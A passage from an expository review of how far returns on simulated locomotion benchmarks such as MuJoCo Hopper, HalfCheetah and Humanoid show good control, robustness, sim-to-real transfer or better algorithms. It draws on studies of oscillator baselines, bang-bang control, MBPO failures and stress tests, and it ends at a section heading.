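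*LPPG-RL* (2025) still lists a bonus of 5 points per step as Humanoid's default. In *Actor-Accelerated Policy Dual Averaging for Reinforcement Learning in Continuous Action Spaces* (2026), a new algorithm averages 5,180 on Humanoid after three million steps, while PPO averages 942. That is a large improvement, but standing still would earn about 5,180. A humanoid that collected 7.4 points per step while running and fell after 700 steps would earn the same amount, so the average alone can't distinguish between the two behaviors.

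Normalized scores can hide the problem further. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rescales each return so that a random policy gets 0 and TD3, an older deep reinforcement learning algorithm, gets 1. TD3's reference return on Humanoid is 5,165, so a humanoid that stood still for a return of 5,000 would get 0.97.

### Fixed rhythms

A linear policy still reacts to what the body senses. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, removed this as well. They used open-loop policies, which play a fixed pattern of motion whatever happens to the body. Each joint $i$ follows an oscillator:

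$$q_i^{\text{des}}(t) = a_i \sin\big(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i\big) + b_i$$

Here $q_i^{\text{des}}$ is the target angle of the joint, $a_i$ is the size of its swing, $b_i$ is the angle it swings around, and $\varphi_i$ shifts its timing relative to the other joints. The phase $\theta_i$ advances at one speed while the sine is positive and at another while it is negative, so a leg can swing forward faster than it pushes back. All joints share these two speeds. HalfCheetah has 19 adjustable numbers: six swings, six centres, five timing shifts (the first is fixed at zero) and two speeds. Raffin and colleagues also fixed the swings and centres for Swimmer, which leaves three.

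They tuned these numbers with CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that keeps a population of candidates and uses only each one's total return. They ran it on five bodies with ten seeds each, and gave every algorithm one million steps of training. The mean returns were:

| Body | Oscillators | Oscillators, triple budget | ARS | PPO | SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 356 | 357 | 267 | 334 | 240 |
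| Hopper | 1,241 | 2,056 | 2,538 | 1,817 | 4,039 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,400 | 4,003 | 2,195 | 1,770 | 10,538 |
| Walker2d | 1,508 | 2,500 | 444 | 1,817 | 3,192 |
| Ant | 1,235 | 2,130 | 1,241 | 796 | 4,514 |

Overall, the oscillators did about as well as PPO and clearly worse than SAC, although they beat every other method on Swimmer. The paper gives PPO the same mean and error on Hopper and Walker2d, so one entry may be a copying mistake.

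Some of these scores are less impressive than they look, because Hopper, Walker2d and Ant earn about one point per step for staying up. An Ant that survives the whole episode and scores 1,235 has earned only about 235 points by moving, and PPO's 796 is less than an Ant would get for standing still. HalfCheetah and Swimmer have no such bonus, so their scores are better evidence. A return of 2,400 on HalfCheetah corresponds to an average speed of about 2.4 metres per second. Raffin and colleagues also removed the timing shifts between joints, so that all the joints moved in unison. HalfCheetah still scored 2,245, but Swimmer went backwards and scored −82.

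The policies aren't completely blind, either. A small controller converts each target angle into a torque, using the joint's actual angle and speed:

$$\text{torque} = k_p\,(q^{\text{des}} - q) - k_d\,\dot q$$

Raffin and colleagues count this controller as part of the environment, because real robots usually come with one. But the standard tasks take torques directly, so the oscillators had some help that the other methods lacked. The controller corrects errors in the joints but has no information about the torso's tilt or height, or about whether a foot is on the ground.

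This still limits how far returns can support claim (b), that the policy controls the body when something disturbs it. A HalfCheetah can score 4,003, and a Hopper 2,056, without sensing whether it is upright, so returns up to those levels can't show that a policy uses feedback to balance. Higher returns may require feedback, though a better search over rhythms could also find higher scores without it.

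### Faulty sensors and a real quadruped

Raffin and colleagues then tested the trained policies with one sensor reading, the body's position, corrupted by random noise, replaced with zero, or fixed at 5. SAC's returns dropped quickly. ARS and PPO also got worse, but less than the other trained methods. The oscillators don't use that sensor, so the faults could not affect them. They did perform worse in a separate test with about 50 random pushes of 5 newtons per episode.

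A second version of SAC, trained with noise on the same sensor, learned to ignore the reading and performed much better under the noise. The sensor had never been necessary for a good score, but the original SAC policies depended on it. A high return on the undisturbed task did not reveal this weakness, which a small change to training could largely fix.

For the hardware test, they used a cat-sized quadruped with eight joints and a spring between each motor and the part it moves. They trained SAC and the oscillators in the Bullet physics engine, with a model of the springs but not of the motors' own dynamics. The reward was the distance covered in five seconds. They used no domain randomization and no extra reward terms for smooth motion. Each method had one million training steps, and they then measured its speed over ten episodes:

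| Method | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Oscillators | 0.55 | 0.36 |

On the real robot, SAC kept about 5% of its simulated speed, while the oscillators kept about 65%. The SAC policy's commands changed rapidly, which made the robot move jerkily and could have damaged its motors. The oscillators produce smooth commands by design, and their speed of 0.36 metres per second was the fastest walk anyone had recorded on this robot.

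The policy with the higher simulated score was nearly useless on the robot, a clear counterexample to treating the score as evidence for claim (c), that control carries over to other physics. But this is one case, with one robot and two methods, and the ten test episodes don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Engineers who plan to put a policy on a robot usually randomize the simulation and penalize jerky commands. The experiment shows what can happen when they train for the score alone, but not how SAC would perform with those measures.

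### Motors at full power

Rapid switching may be the correct solution to the task as written. In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) studied policies that run every motor only at full power, in one direction or the other. Control theorists call this bang-bang control and have known since the 1950s that it is often the fastest way to reach a target.

The explanation comes from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a standard result in control theory. Suppose a single command $a$ between −1 and 1 changes the body's motion in proportion to its size. At each moment, the best command maximizes

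$$k\,a - c(a)$$

where $k$ is the amount of later reward that a unit of command adds, and $c(a)$ is the effort penalty. Without a penalty this is a straight line in $a$, so its highest point is at −1 or 1 (unless $k$ is exactly zero). With a quadratic penalty $w a^2$, the best command is $k/2w$, or full power if that exceeds the limits. HalfCheetah's weight in Gym is 0.1, which means that full power is best whenever a unit of command is worth more than 0.2 points of later reward. Most of the DeepMind suite tasks that Seyde and colleagues used, including the running cheetah, have no effort penalty at all.

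"Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?" restricted four quite different algorithms, including PPO and SAC, to the two extremes of the usual continuous range of commands, which is known as bang-bang control. On most of the DeepMind tasks, the restricted policies performed about as well as the ordinary ones. The ordinary policies had mostly drifted to the extremes without being restricted, especially on the walker and the quadruped. Bang-bang policies that learned by imitating ordinary trained policies did well on every task except Humanoid.

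Both kinds of policy lost similar amounts of performance when Seyde and colleagues delayed, froze or dropped sensor signals, or reduced the rate of control. They suggest that the body's inertia smooths out the jumps in the crude policy's commands. Adding penalties for large or sudden commands made the motion smoother but only slightly more robust, and it reduced the quadruped's score on the original reward.

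These tests were all in simulation, where switching a motor back and forth at full power causes no wear. The reward has no term for damage either, so a policy that would damage a robot can reach a top score, and it may also pass a stress test in simulation. Such a policy isn't necessarily exploiting the simulator, because full power might also be fastest on a real body. Seyde and colleagues concluded that return alone is "not sufficient for comparing the merit of different algorithms".

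### Recht's argument that the tasks are easy

Recht drew a much broader conclusion from the success of random search. His argument, from the blog post and the survey that followed it, goes roughly like this:

1. Linear policies found by random search match the best deep methods on these tasks.
2. A task that such a simple method can solve is easy.
3. Walking is hard for real robots because contact with the ground is abrupt, and MuJoCo smooths contacts in order to run fast.
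4. The high-scoring gaits look as though they would fail in reality.

In the survey, Recht concluded from this that the benchmarks seem to be more about "taking advantage of simulation approximations" than learning to walk.

The claim that linear policies match deep methods was already false for HalfCheetah in 2018, and since then it has held up better on some tasks than on others. The table below compares the best linear policies with the highest mean returns for deep methods in three papers. The deep-method returns for Hopper and Humanoid come from *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Those for HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Ant come from *FlashSAC* (2026), which lists near-final scores for an algorithm called TD7. The Swimmer return is for PPO and comes from Raffin and colleagues.

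| Body | Best linear policy, 2018 | Deep methods, highest mean |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 365 | 334 |
| Hopper | 3,909 | 4,151 |
| HalfCheetah | 6,722 | 18,165 |
| Walker2d | 11,389 | 7,397 |
| Ant | 5,146 | 10,133 |
| Humanoid | 11,600 | 11,703 |

Deep methods are far ahead on HalfCheetah and Ant, about level on Hopper and Humanoid, and behind on Walker2d. The comparison is rough, because the linear scores are single best policies on an older version of the tasks and the deep scores are averages. The amount of training also differs enormously. ARS needed 142,600 episodes, or up to 143 million steps, just to reach 6,000 on Humanoid, while the deep method that averaged 11,703 had one million steps. *CAE* (2025) also comes close to the linear record on Humanoid with a small budget, reporting 10,333 after two million steps. A better algorithm can therefore gain a lot on these tasks, even if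 a matrix is enough to represent a good policy.

However, higher scores don't rule out exploitation of the simulator. A HalfCheetah return of 18,165 means an average speed of more than 18 metres per second, or 65 kilometres per hour. That speed could reflect excellent control, unrealistic physics or both, since each would raise the return.

Nobody knows the highest possible return on these tasks, so it is also unclear what "easy" means. Recht and his co-authors proposed comparing algorithms on the linear quadratic regulator instead. In this classic control problem, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the command, plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. When the weights are known, engineers can compute the best policy exactly. ARS, which had done well on the simulated robots, found nearly optimal policies on an instance with three state variables, but it needed orders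 of magnitude more data than estimating the weights and computing a policy from them.

A task may still be a valid test of locomotion even if a simple policy scores well on it. Real walking is rhythmic, and Raffin and colleagues took the idea for their oscillators from the neural circuits that generate rhythmic movement in animals. Their oscillators worked on a real robot, so a simple policy can have some real competence. But its good score on flat ground shows that the task doesn't require the recovery and adjustment that people usually mean by balance. Raffin and colleagues accept that open-loop control can't recover from a fall and that harder settings need feedback.

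The claim about smoothed contacts is the weakest part of the argument. MuJoCo does smooth contacts, but neither Recht nor Mania and colleagues tested whether the high-scoring policies depended on the smoothing. They inferred this dependence largely from how the gaits looked. An odd gait may only reflect a reward that doesn't specify how to move, as with the cheetah on its back. Recht gives some evidence for this explanation in his survey, where he describes controllers that repeatedly plan a short time ahead inside MuJoCo and says their gaits look considerably better than those from popular reinforcement learning methods. MuJoCo therefore allows more natural walking, so its contact model can't be the whole reason for the strange gaits.

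Mania and colleagues wrote, more cautiously, that it is hard to call one algorithm better than another from simulation alone, because one of them "might be exploiting particularities of the simulator used".

Recht also argued in 2018 that conferences should stop using these scores to decide which papers to accept. Researchers still use the tasks. *WarpSAC* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) includes the Gym bodies among eight families of benchmarks for a new algorithm, along with simulated models of commercial humanoids and a test on a physical one.

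## Whether the benchmarks test training algorithms or controllers

Someone could accept everything the simple baselines revealed and still defend the benchmarks as a way to compare training algorithms, not to produce useful policies. On this view, if two algorithms train on the same task for the same number of steps and one earns twice the return, it is better at finding rewarding behaviour, whatever that behaviour looks like. A cheetah on its back doesn't matter as long as the same algorithm would also win on the problems people care about. Someone who argues this way keeps claim (d), that a high return indicates a good algorithm, but gives up claims (b) and (c), which concern the policy. *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which proposes new test tasks, similarly describes the standard ones as effective for comparing relative performance but hard to use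 for finding out why a method fails.

The defence holds only if an algorithm that does well on a benchmark also does well on other tasks with similar objectives. Voelcker and colleagues state this as a minimum requirement for a benchmark.

Odd gaits can affect comparisons between training algorithms. Suppose one algorithm beats another only because it explores more wildly and finds a collision between the legs that throws the body forward. On a task without that glitch, the other algorithm might win. The ranking carries over to another task only if the reason for the win is also present there. Running the same algorithms on both tasks tests directly whether the ranking holds.

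### Two versions of Hopper

Voelcker and colleagues compared the Gym and DeepMind versions of Hopper. Both simulate a one-legged body in MuJoCo and reward forward hopping. The DeepMind body has an extra link in its torso and a fourth motor. When it falls, it gets no reward, but the episode continues.

They trained four algorithms, all of which first appeared in papers that used the Gym version:

- SAC learns only from what happens in the simulator.
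- MBPO (model-based policy optimization) adds a neural network that predicts the next state and reward, and trains SAC on the predictions as well as on real experience.
- ALM (aligned latent models) also learns a predictive model, but predicts a compressed description of the state.
- DIAYN ("diversity is all you need") receives no reward from the task. It tries to learn a set of behaviours, called skills, that a classifier can tell apart.

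Over 30 training runs, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC on the Gym version. On the DeepMind version, SAC performed poorly, but MBPO and ALM earned no reward. A researcher would therefore adopt or reject the model-based methods depending on which version they tested on.

Early termination was an obvious possible cause, so the comparison included a third version, Gym's Hopper without the termination rule. MBPO did badly there, while SAC and ALM got about the same returns as before. Termination may therefore explain some of MBPO's difficulty, but not ALM's.

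DIAYN has no return to compare, so Voelcker and colleagues judged its skills by eye. The original paper had shown a Gym Hopper performing a variety of dynamic movements. In nearly all the skills that Voelcker and colleagues displayed from one run on the DeepMind version, the Hopper moved into a pose within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there. Contorted poses are easy for a classifier to tell apart, and the Hopper can lie on the floor in one of them because the DeepMind version doesn't end the episode when it falls. The dynamic skills in the original paper therefore depended partly on Gym's termination rule.

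One can object that these are different tasks, since even the sensed values and motor commands differ. Voelcker and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that researchers choose benchmarks by intuitive labels such as "legged robot", which are of little use if results don't carry over between two Hopper tasks. They would like researchers to use measurable properties instead, such as how far ahead an algorithm must look to find good actions. They also point to ImageNet, an image recognition benchmark, where the ranking of algorithms has proved more stable.

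The study covers one body and trains each algorithm from scratch on each version. It never runs a Gym-trained policy in the DeepMind version, so it is evidence about claim (d) but not about whether a controller transfers.

### Synthetic experience on 21 tasks

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2024) extended the comparison to six Gym tasks and 15 DeepMind tasks, with six runs on each. MBPO suits this kind of test because removing its synthetic data leaves plain SAC, so any difference between the two comes from adding that data. By default, the synthetic data, which consists of a model's predictions, makes up 95% of each training batch.

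MBPO matched or beat SAC on every Gym task, but at best matched it on the DeepMind suite, where it never outperformed a random policy on six tasks. ALM also failed on six tasks, but learned them well when the synthetic data was removed.

MBPO had about 1,000 citations by late 2024, yet Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found only two earlier studies that had run it on the DeepMind suite. Its long running time may have contributed. They estimate that the original code would have needed 104 days on one graphics processor to produce the results for the six failing tasks, while their own version took about four days.

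They then looked for the cause. The model's predictions were off by less than 25% on the Gym tasks, by more than 25% on the failing DeepMind tasks, and by more than 100% on the two hopper tasks. But a series of attempted repairs didn't close the gap:

| Suspected cause | Attempted repair | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate predictions | Replace the learned model with the simulator itself | Policies improved, but with no consistent advantage over SAC on four of six tasks |
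| Runaway estimates of future reward | Normalize the layers of the network that makes them | Less extreme estimates, but SAC still did better overall |
| Networks that lose the ability to learn | Reset SAC's networks every 20,000 steps | Progress on three of six tasks, but SAC with the same resets did better on most |
| Poor tuning | Try 174 combinations of settings in 441 runs on two tasks | No consistent improvement |

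Barkley and Fridovich-Keil concluded that the gap was fundamental and that they could not fix it. They fixed most of it within a year.

*A Forensic Analysis of Synthetic Data in RL* (Barkley and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) traced the failures to two design choices. First, MBPO's model predicts the state and the reward together, as one list of numbers. On the failing tasks the two were on very different scales, so training did little to improve the reward predictions. For a humanoid learning to stand, the model predicted rewards close to zero even for experience that had earned much more. Because 95% of the training data used these predicted rewards, the algorithm learned to expect little reward from any action. Second, the model predicted the change in state instead of the new state, which made its predictions less reliable on these tasks.

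The repair puts all the predicted quantities on a common scale and has the model predict the new state directly. Either change alone left returns low. With both, MBPO beat SAC on five of the seven tasks that the later paper counts as failures, and it kept its good results on Gym. It still failed on the two hopper tasks. On the hopper task that only requires standing, removing a contact-force sensor was enough for MBPO to match SAC. Two later methods based on MBPO, which filter or penalize uncertain predictions, also failed on the humanoid standing task until they received the same repair.

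So both suites had been misleading. Gym results didn't reveal a flaw that later methods inherited, and people who saw only the DeepMind results could have concluded that synthetic data was useless there, when the problem was a faulty implementation of a sound idea. A return measures the performance of one program with one set of settings. Researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about the idea behind the program, which requires further argument.

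### How far two suites agree

MBPO could be an unlucky case. A broader comparison comes from Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced an algorithm called MR.Q and tested it against four others on five Gym bodies and 28 DeepMind tasks. Each algorithm had ten runs per task and kept its settings fixed. The mean scores were:

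| Algorithm | Gym average (TD3 = 1) | DeepMind average (maximum 1,000) | Gym Hopper | DeepMind hopper, hopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD7 | 1.57 | 566 | 3,511 | 87 |
| MR.Q | 1.46 | 835 | 2,692 | 251 |
| TD-MPC2 | 1.04 | 783 | 2,081 | 425 |
| Dreamer V3 | 0.76 | 530 | 2,666 | 116 |
| PPO | 0.45 | 254 | 3,022 | 10 |

Fujimoto and colleagues describe a "striking lack of positive transfer between benchmarks", but the average scores on the two suites agree somewhat better than that suggests. Their Spearman rank correlation is 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the algorithms are in the same order and −1 means the orders are opposite. Dreamer V3 is fourth and PPO last on both suites, and only the order of the top three differs. One would expect this pattern from restriction of range.

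The rankings of algorithms agree less reliably on single bodies. The paper's mean scores give a rank correlation of about 0.9 between Gym's Humanoid and the DeepMind humanoid's running task, 0.7 for the two cheetahs, 0.4 for the walkers (again running) and −0.8 for the hoppers. These figures are crude because they cover only five algorithms. Two random orderings would have a correlation of at least 0.8, positive or negative, about 13% of the time. Several of the Gym Hopper scores also have overlapping confidence intervals, so their exact order may be due to chance. Chance doesn't explain the difference for PPO, which ranks second on Gym's Hopper but earns 10 points out of 1,000 on DeepMind's.

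Rankings can also agree when the policies do very different things. Dreamer V3 averages 4,217 on Gym's Humanoid, less than it would get for standing still. On the DeepMind humanoid it scores 5 for standing, 1 for walking and 0 for running.

Tuning probably accounts for some of the disagreement. Fujimoto and colleagues ran TD7 with the settings its developers recommend for Gym, and Dreamer V3 with those recommended for the DeepMind suite. Their experiments with MR.Q show how easily a design can be fitted to one suite. Changing how MR.Q learns to predict rewards raised its Gym average by 0.10, which could be chance, and lowered its DeepMind average by about 60 points. A developer who tested only on Gym might well have kept the change.

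The problem extends to methods that learn from recorded data instead of trial and error. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that the ranking of these algorithms changed substantially from one collection of tasks to another, which its overall leaderboard did not show.

### Seeds and starting poses

Even on a single task, a ranking can be partly luck. The random seed determines the network's initial weights and the noise in exploration, and runs that differ only in their seeds can end with very different returns. Henderson and colleagues warned in 2017 that this variation, together with randomness in the tasks, made published results hard to interpret. The variation was still large in the later comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues, where TD-MPC2's mean return on Ant over ten runs was 4,751, with a 95% confidence interval from 3,012 to 6,261.

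A large enough difference between algorithms can be seen despite the variation between runs. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two algorithms, DQN and Rainbow, 100 times on each of five Atari games. Both varied a lot from run to run, but on the games where Rainbow dominated, even its near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best ones.

More runs won't help if the result depends on how someone set up the task. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, kept one algorithm, TD3, and changed the tasks around it, using the Bullet engine and ten runs per setting. One of their experiments varied the starting pose, which is nearly the same in every standard episode. They drew the joint angles from a wider range, up to everything the joints allow, and compared policies trained on the standard start with policies trained on the wider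 one:

| Body and range of starting angles | Trained on the standard start | Trained on the wider start |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, 30% of full range | 644 | 2,359 |
| Walker2D, full range | 10 | 585 |
| Ant, full range | 1,647 | 3,139 |
| HalfCheetah, full range | 2,118 | 2,002 |

The Walker2D policy earned a return of 2,459 from the standard start. Its return fell by about three quarters when the starting angles covered 30% of the full range, but a policy trained on that range earned nearly as much there as the original had from the standard start. HalfCheetah's return barely depended on the starting angles used in training. Reda and colleagues suggest that Ant and HalfCheetah are stable after falling to the ground, so many starting poses soon lead to similar positions.

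These numbers support the defence. The standard Walker2D policy is a poor controller by the criterion in claim (b), but TD3 could produce a much more robust one when the task required it. The weakness came from the task, so it would be unfair to blame the algorithm. But anyone who makes this argument can't also cite the standard score as evidence of balance.

Reda and colleagues used a single algorithm for these experiments, so they didn't test whether rankings change. A change in rankings is plausible, though, because their other changes had uneven effects. Removing the ground contact sensors lowered the final return for Ant but not for Hopper, Walker2D or HalfCheetah, and adding the positions of the joints in space sped up learning for Humanoid but did almost nothing for Walker2D. An algorithm that copes well with missing information would gain from some of these choices and not from others.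 Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, also consider comparisons highly sensitive to the design of the task and its reward. They propose test systems whose best policy is known in advance, which would let researchers measure how far an algorithm is from the optimum instead of comparing it with other algorithms.

### Algorithms that do well on both families

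Some algorithms do reasonably well on both suites. TD-MPC2 learns a model of the task and uses it to plan a few steps ahead before every command. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2's developers ran it with one set of settings on 104 tasks from four suites, including robot arms and simulated muscles, and that it outperformed SAC and Dreamer V3 on all four. These included the DeepMind suite but not Gym. To test it on Gym, Fujimoto and colleagues had to use a separate version of the code that handles early terminations. TD-MPC2 averaged about the same as TD3 there, but had the lowest Hopper score of the five algorithms.

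MR.Q performs more evenly, ranking first on the DeepMind tasks and a close second on Gym. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) adds planning to MR.Q and reports consistent improvements over earlier methods on more than 50 tasks from several suites, again with fixed settings.

When Chang and colleagues added TD-MPC2's planning procedure to MR.Q, MR.Q's scores on the DeepMind tasks fell, although the same procedure improved TD-MPC2 and the two models were about equally accurate. They traced the problem to overestimates of future reward and corrected it by taking the lowest of several estimates. As with MBPO, the benchmark result depended on a detail of the program outside the idea being tested.

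The success of these algorithms shows that suites don't have to disagree, and it allows a better defence. A high average over dozens of tasks from several suites, achieved without adjusting the settings for each task, is decent evidence for claim (d). A big lead on one full suite is weaker evidence, and a narrow lead on one hopper task is almost none. Developers can still tune an algorithm to four suites as they once did to one, though it is harder. An average can also include complete failures on some tasks, so *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends focusing less on overall scores and analysing results game by game.

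### Counting steps or counting hours

All the comparisons between Gym and the DeepMind suite gave the algorithms a limited number of simulation steps. In *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026) compared how quickly PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 learned 18 DeepMind tasks, measured in both simulation steps and elapsed time. SAC and TD-MPC2 generally learned faster per step. PPO often reached a good return in less time, most clearly on the running cheetah, because it trained on 2,048 copies of the simulation at once while the others used one. Hamed and colleagues ran each algorithm in the usual way, but they note that parallel versions of SAC exist and might change the result.

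Engineers who train robot controllers in simulation mostly use PPO, which finished last on both suites in the comparison by Fujimoto and colleagues. In this case, agreement between the benchmarks did not predict what people would find useful. A defender can fairly reply that the benchmarks correctly measured how well each algorithm learns from scarce data, and that an engineer with a fast simulator has plenty of data. But this reply narrows claim (d) considerably, because an algorithm that learns well from scarce data may be the wrong choice when data is plentiful.

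## Tests with pushes, terrain, sensor faults and changed dynamics

Researchers usually use stress tests to examine claim (b), that the policy controls the body when something disturbs it. These tests add conditions that the standard score leaves out. An engineer can't tell from even a reliable ranking of algorithms whether a particular policy will keep the robot upright when someone bumps into it.

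### How a stress test works

The tester takes a trained policy, switches off learning, and changes one condition, such as the force of a push. After running many episodes at each of several forces, the tester plots the average return, or the share of episodes in which the body stays up, against force. The average return at zero force is the ordinary benchmark score. Suppose policy A scores 5,000 without pushes and 1,000 with pushes of 50 newtons, while policy B scores 4,200 without them and 3,900 with them. A has the higher benchmark score, but B is the better choice where pushes are likely.

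Gu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Gymnasium*, built a benchmark of more than 60 tasks for tests like this. A disturbance can affect the sensed values, the motor commands, or the body and its surroundings. Testers choose it in roughly three ways:

- They draw it at random, for example by adding noise to a sensor. This estimates how often the policy fails under that particular mix of disturbances.
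- They search for the most harmful disturbance within a size limit. This can prove that a failure exists, but not how often it would come up.
- They change a physical parameter, such as mass or friction, for the whole episode. This shows how much the policy depends on the values it trained with.

Results also depend on whether the policy was trained with the disturbance. Gu and colleagues added random noise to HalfCheetah's sensed values or motor commands, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15. Commands range from −1 to 1, so these errors are fairly small. Returns still fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when it was added only in testing. SAC's returns fell similarly when Raffin and colleagues corrupted a position sensor. Adding noise only in testing evaluates the finished policy, while letting the algorithm train with the noise gives something closer to evidence for claim (d),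 that the algorithm is good.

### A walking cycle that cannot take a push

Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, trained simple policies on the Gym tasks a year before Augmented Random Search. One type was linear. The other, called an RBF policy (for radial basis function), first converts the sensed values $s_j$ into features:

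$$y_i = \sin\Big(\frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\, s_j}{\nu} + \varphi_i\Big)$$

The numbers $P_{ij}$ and $\varphi_i$ are random, $\nu$ sets how fast the waves vary, and training never changes any of them. It only learns how to weight the features in each motor command. The table compares the two types with published scores for neural networks trained with TRPO:

| Body | Linear | RBF | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
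| Swimmer | 366 | 365 | 131 |
| Hopper | 3,651 | 3,810 | 3,668 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,149 | 6,620 | 4,800 |
| Walker2d | 5,234 | 5,867 | 5,594 |
| Ant | 4,607 | 4,816 | 5,007 |
| Humanoid | 6,440 | 6,849 | 6,482 |

The RBF policies beat the networks on five of the six bodies with exploration noise switched off, but on only three with it on.

The high-scoring walker walked very well if it started upright and close to its usual stride, but even small pushes made it fall, and it couldn't get up. The swimmer, which also scored high, couldn't turn back after Rajeswaran and colleagues changed its heading. They concluded that conventional training produces a repeating cycle of movement without the ability to recover from disturbances.

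The return doesn't reveal this weakness because of how the tasks start and end. If $V(s)$ is the return that a policy would collect from state $s$, and $\rho$ is the distribution of starting states, then the score is

$$J = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\rho}\,[V(s)]$$

The standard tasks always start from nearly the same pose, so the score depends almost entirely on $V$ near that pose. Suppose a walker would collect 5,000 points from an upright start but only 10 from a start with its torso tilted by 20 degrees. It would score 5,000 if every episode started upright, but would average 4,002 if a fifth of the episodes started tilted.

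Early termination adds to the problem because a learner whose episode ends when it falls never experiences lying on the floor, so it can't learn to get up. The score is also the same whether the walker would have got up within a second or stayed down. Termination does penalize falls, but on a flat floor without pushes, a policy can avoid falling by repeating the same stride.

Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore redesigned the tasks. They removed the termination rules and varied the starting states, so that the walker sometimes began lying on the ground and the swimmer faced in different directions. They also changed some masses and motor strengths. For Hopper and the walker, the new reward was

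$$r = v_x - 3\,(p_z - p_z^{\text{des}})^2 - 0.1\,\lVert a\rVert^2$$

where $v_x$ is the forward speed, $p_z$ the height of the torso, $p_z^{\text{des}}$ the desired height and $a$ the motor commands. Lying down now costs points at every step. Hopper learned to get up before hopping forward, and the walker learned both to get up and to walk.

They then compared policies trained in three ways: with early termination, with narrow starts and no early termination, and with varied starts and no early termination. They pushed Hopper and the walker along the direction of travel for half a second and measured how far each travelled. For Swimmer, they instead changed the heading by up to 90 degrees. None of the policies had been trained with these disturbances, but the ones trained with varied starts did best. Training on more states was enough to make them more robust, which fits the later results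 of Reda and colleagues with wider starting poses.

The redesigned walker task also showed clearer differences between policy types. An RBF policy with 500 features scored highest, followed by a neural network. A linear policy could get up and move forward, but it never learned as efficient a gait.

### Equal returns and altered weights

A policy can also be sensitive to small changes in its weights. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2018) compared humanoid policies from three training methods. Each policy was a network with about 167,000 weights and scored around 6,000 points.

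The methods were TRPO, a genetic algorithm that repeatedly mutates the best networks in a population, and an evolution strategy (ES). ES works much like Augmented Random Search, moving the network's weights toward randomly altered copies that score well. In effect, it maximizes

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\varepsilon}\,[f(\theta + \varepsilon)]$$

where $\theta$ is the list of weights, $f$ the return, and $\varepsilon$ random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. A network that earns a high return only with very precise weights does badly by this measure, because most of its altered copies fail.

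Lehman and colleagues took ten networks from each method and made 1,000 copies of each, altered with the same amount of noise that ES uses. They divided the median return of the copies by the return of the original, so 0.5 means the typical copy earned half as much. ES networks scored significantly higher than TRPO networks, which scored higher than those from the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm had trained with much smaller mutations, but its networks were less robust than the ES networks even when the test used those smaller mutations.

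A return of 6,000 therefore doesn't show whether a humanoid policy can tolerate small changes to its weights. Most of that return is the bonus for staying upright, so a low ratio probably means that the altered copies fell early. But the test favored ES, which had trained under this kind of noise, and a robot's weights don't normally change while it walks. Lehman and colleagues left open whether the same networks would cope better with other disturbances, such as noise in the task.

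### Heavier torsos and weaker motors

In *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) varied motor strength, torso density and joint friction in versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper. They counted an episode as a success if the body walked 20 metres. Unlike returns, this measure does not include the effort penalty, which may be larger for a heavier body on the same walk.

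Each body had a default version, a moderate version with random values around the defaults, and an extreme version with values further out. HalfCheetah's torso density, for example, varied by up to 25% in the moderate version and by 25% to 50% in the extreme one. The table gives success rates for PPO and for EPOpt, a variant that concentrates training on the episodes with the lowest returns:

| Body and algorithm | Default in training and testing | Moderate in training and testing | Testing outside the training range |
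|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, PPO | 96.6% | 95.0% | 38.5% |
| HalfCheetah, EPOpt | 99.8% | 99.3% | 53.4% |
| Hopper, PPO | 85.5% | 39.7% | 10.4% |
| Hopper, EPOpt | 58.6% | 80.8% | 21.4% |

The last column is the geometric mean of three success rates, so one low rate can pull it down a long way. Rates of 80%, 40% and 2% average about 41%, but their geometric mean is about 19%. Packer and colleagues chose the ranges by hand so that a policy trained on the default body would struggle with moderate changes and fail with extreme ones. The drop therefore partly reflects their choice of ranges and doesn't show how a policy would cope with the variation among real robots.

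PPO could learn a policy for a range of HalfCheetahs almost as easily as for one, but it struggled to do so for a range of Hoppers. A high score on the default Hopper therefore poorly predicted the same algorithm's performance on slightly different Hoppers.

Varied training also made the cheetah lean forward and take shorter, stiffer, twitching strides. This gait was slower but apparently helped it recover after pitching onto its face. A benchmark that rewards distance on the default body would score this gait lower, even though it may reflect better control.

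### Searching for the worst disturbance

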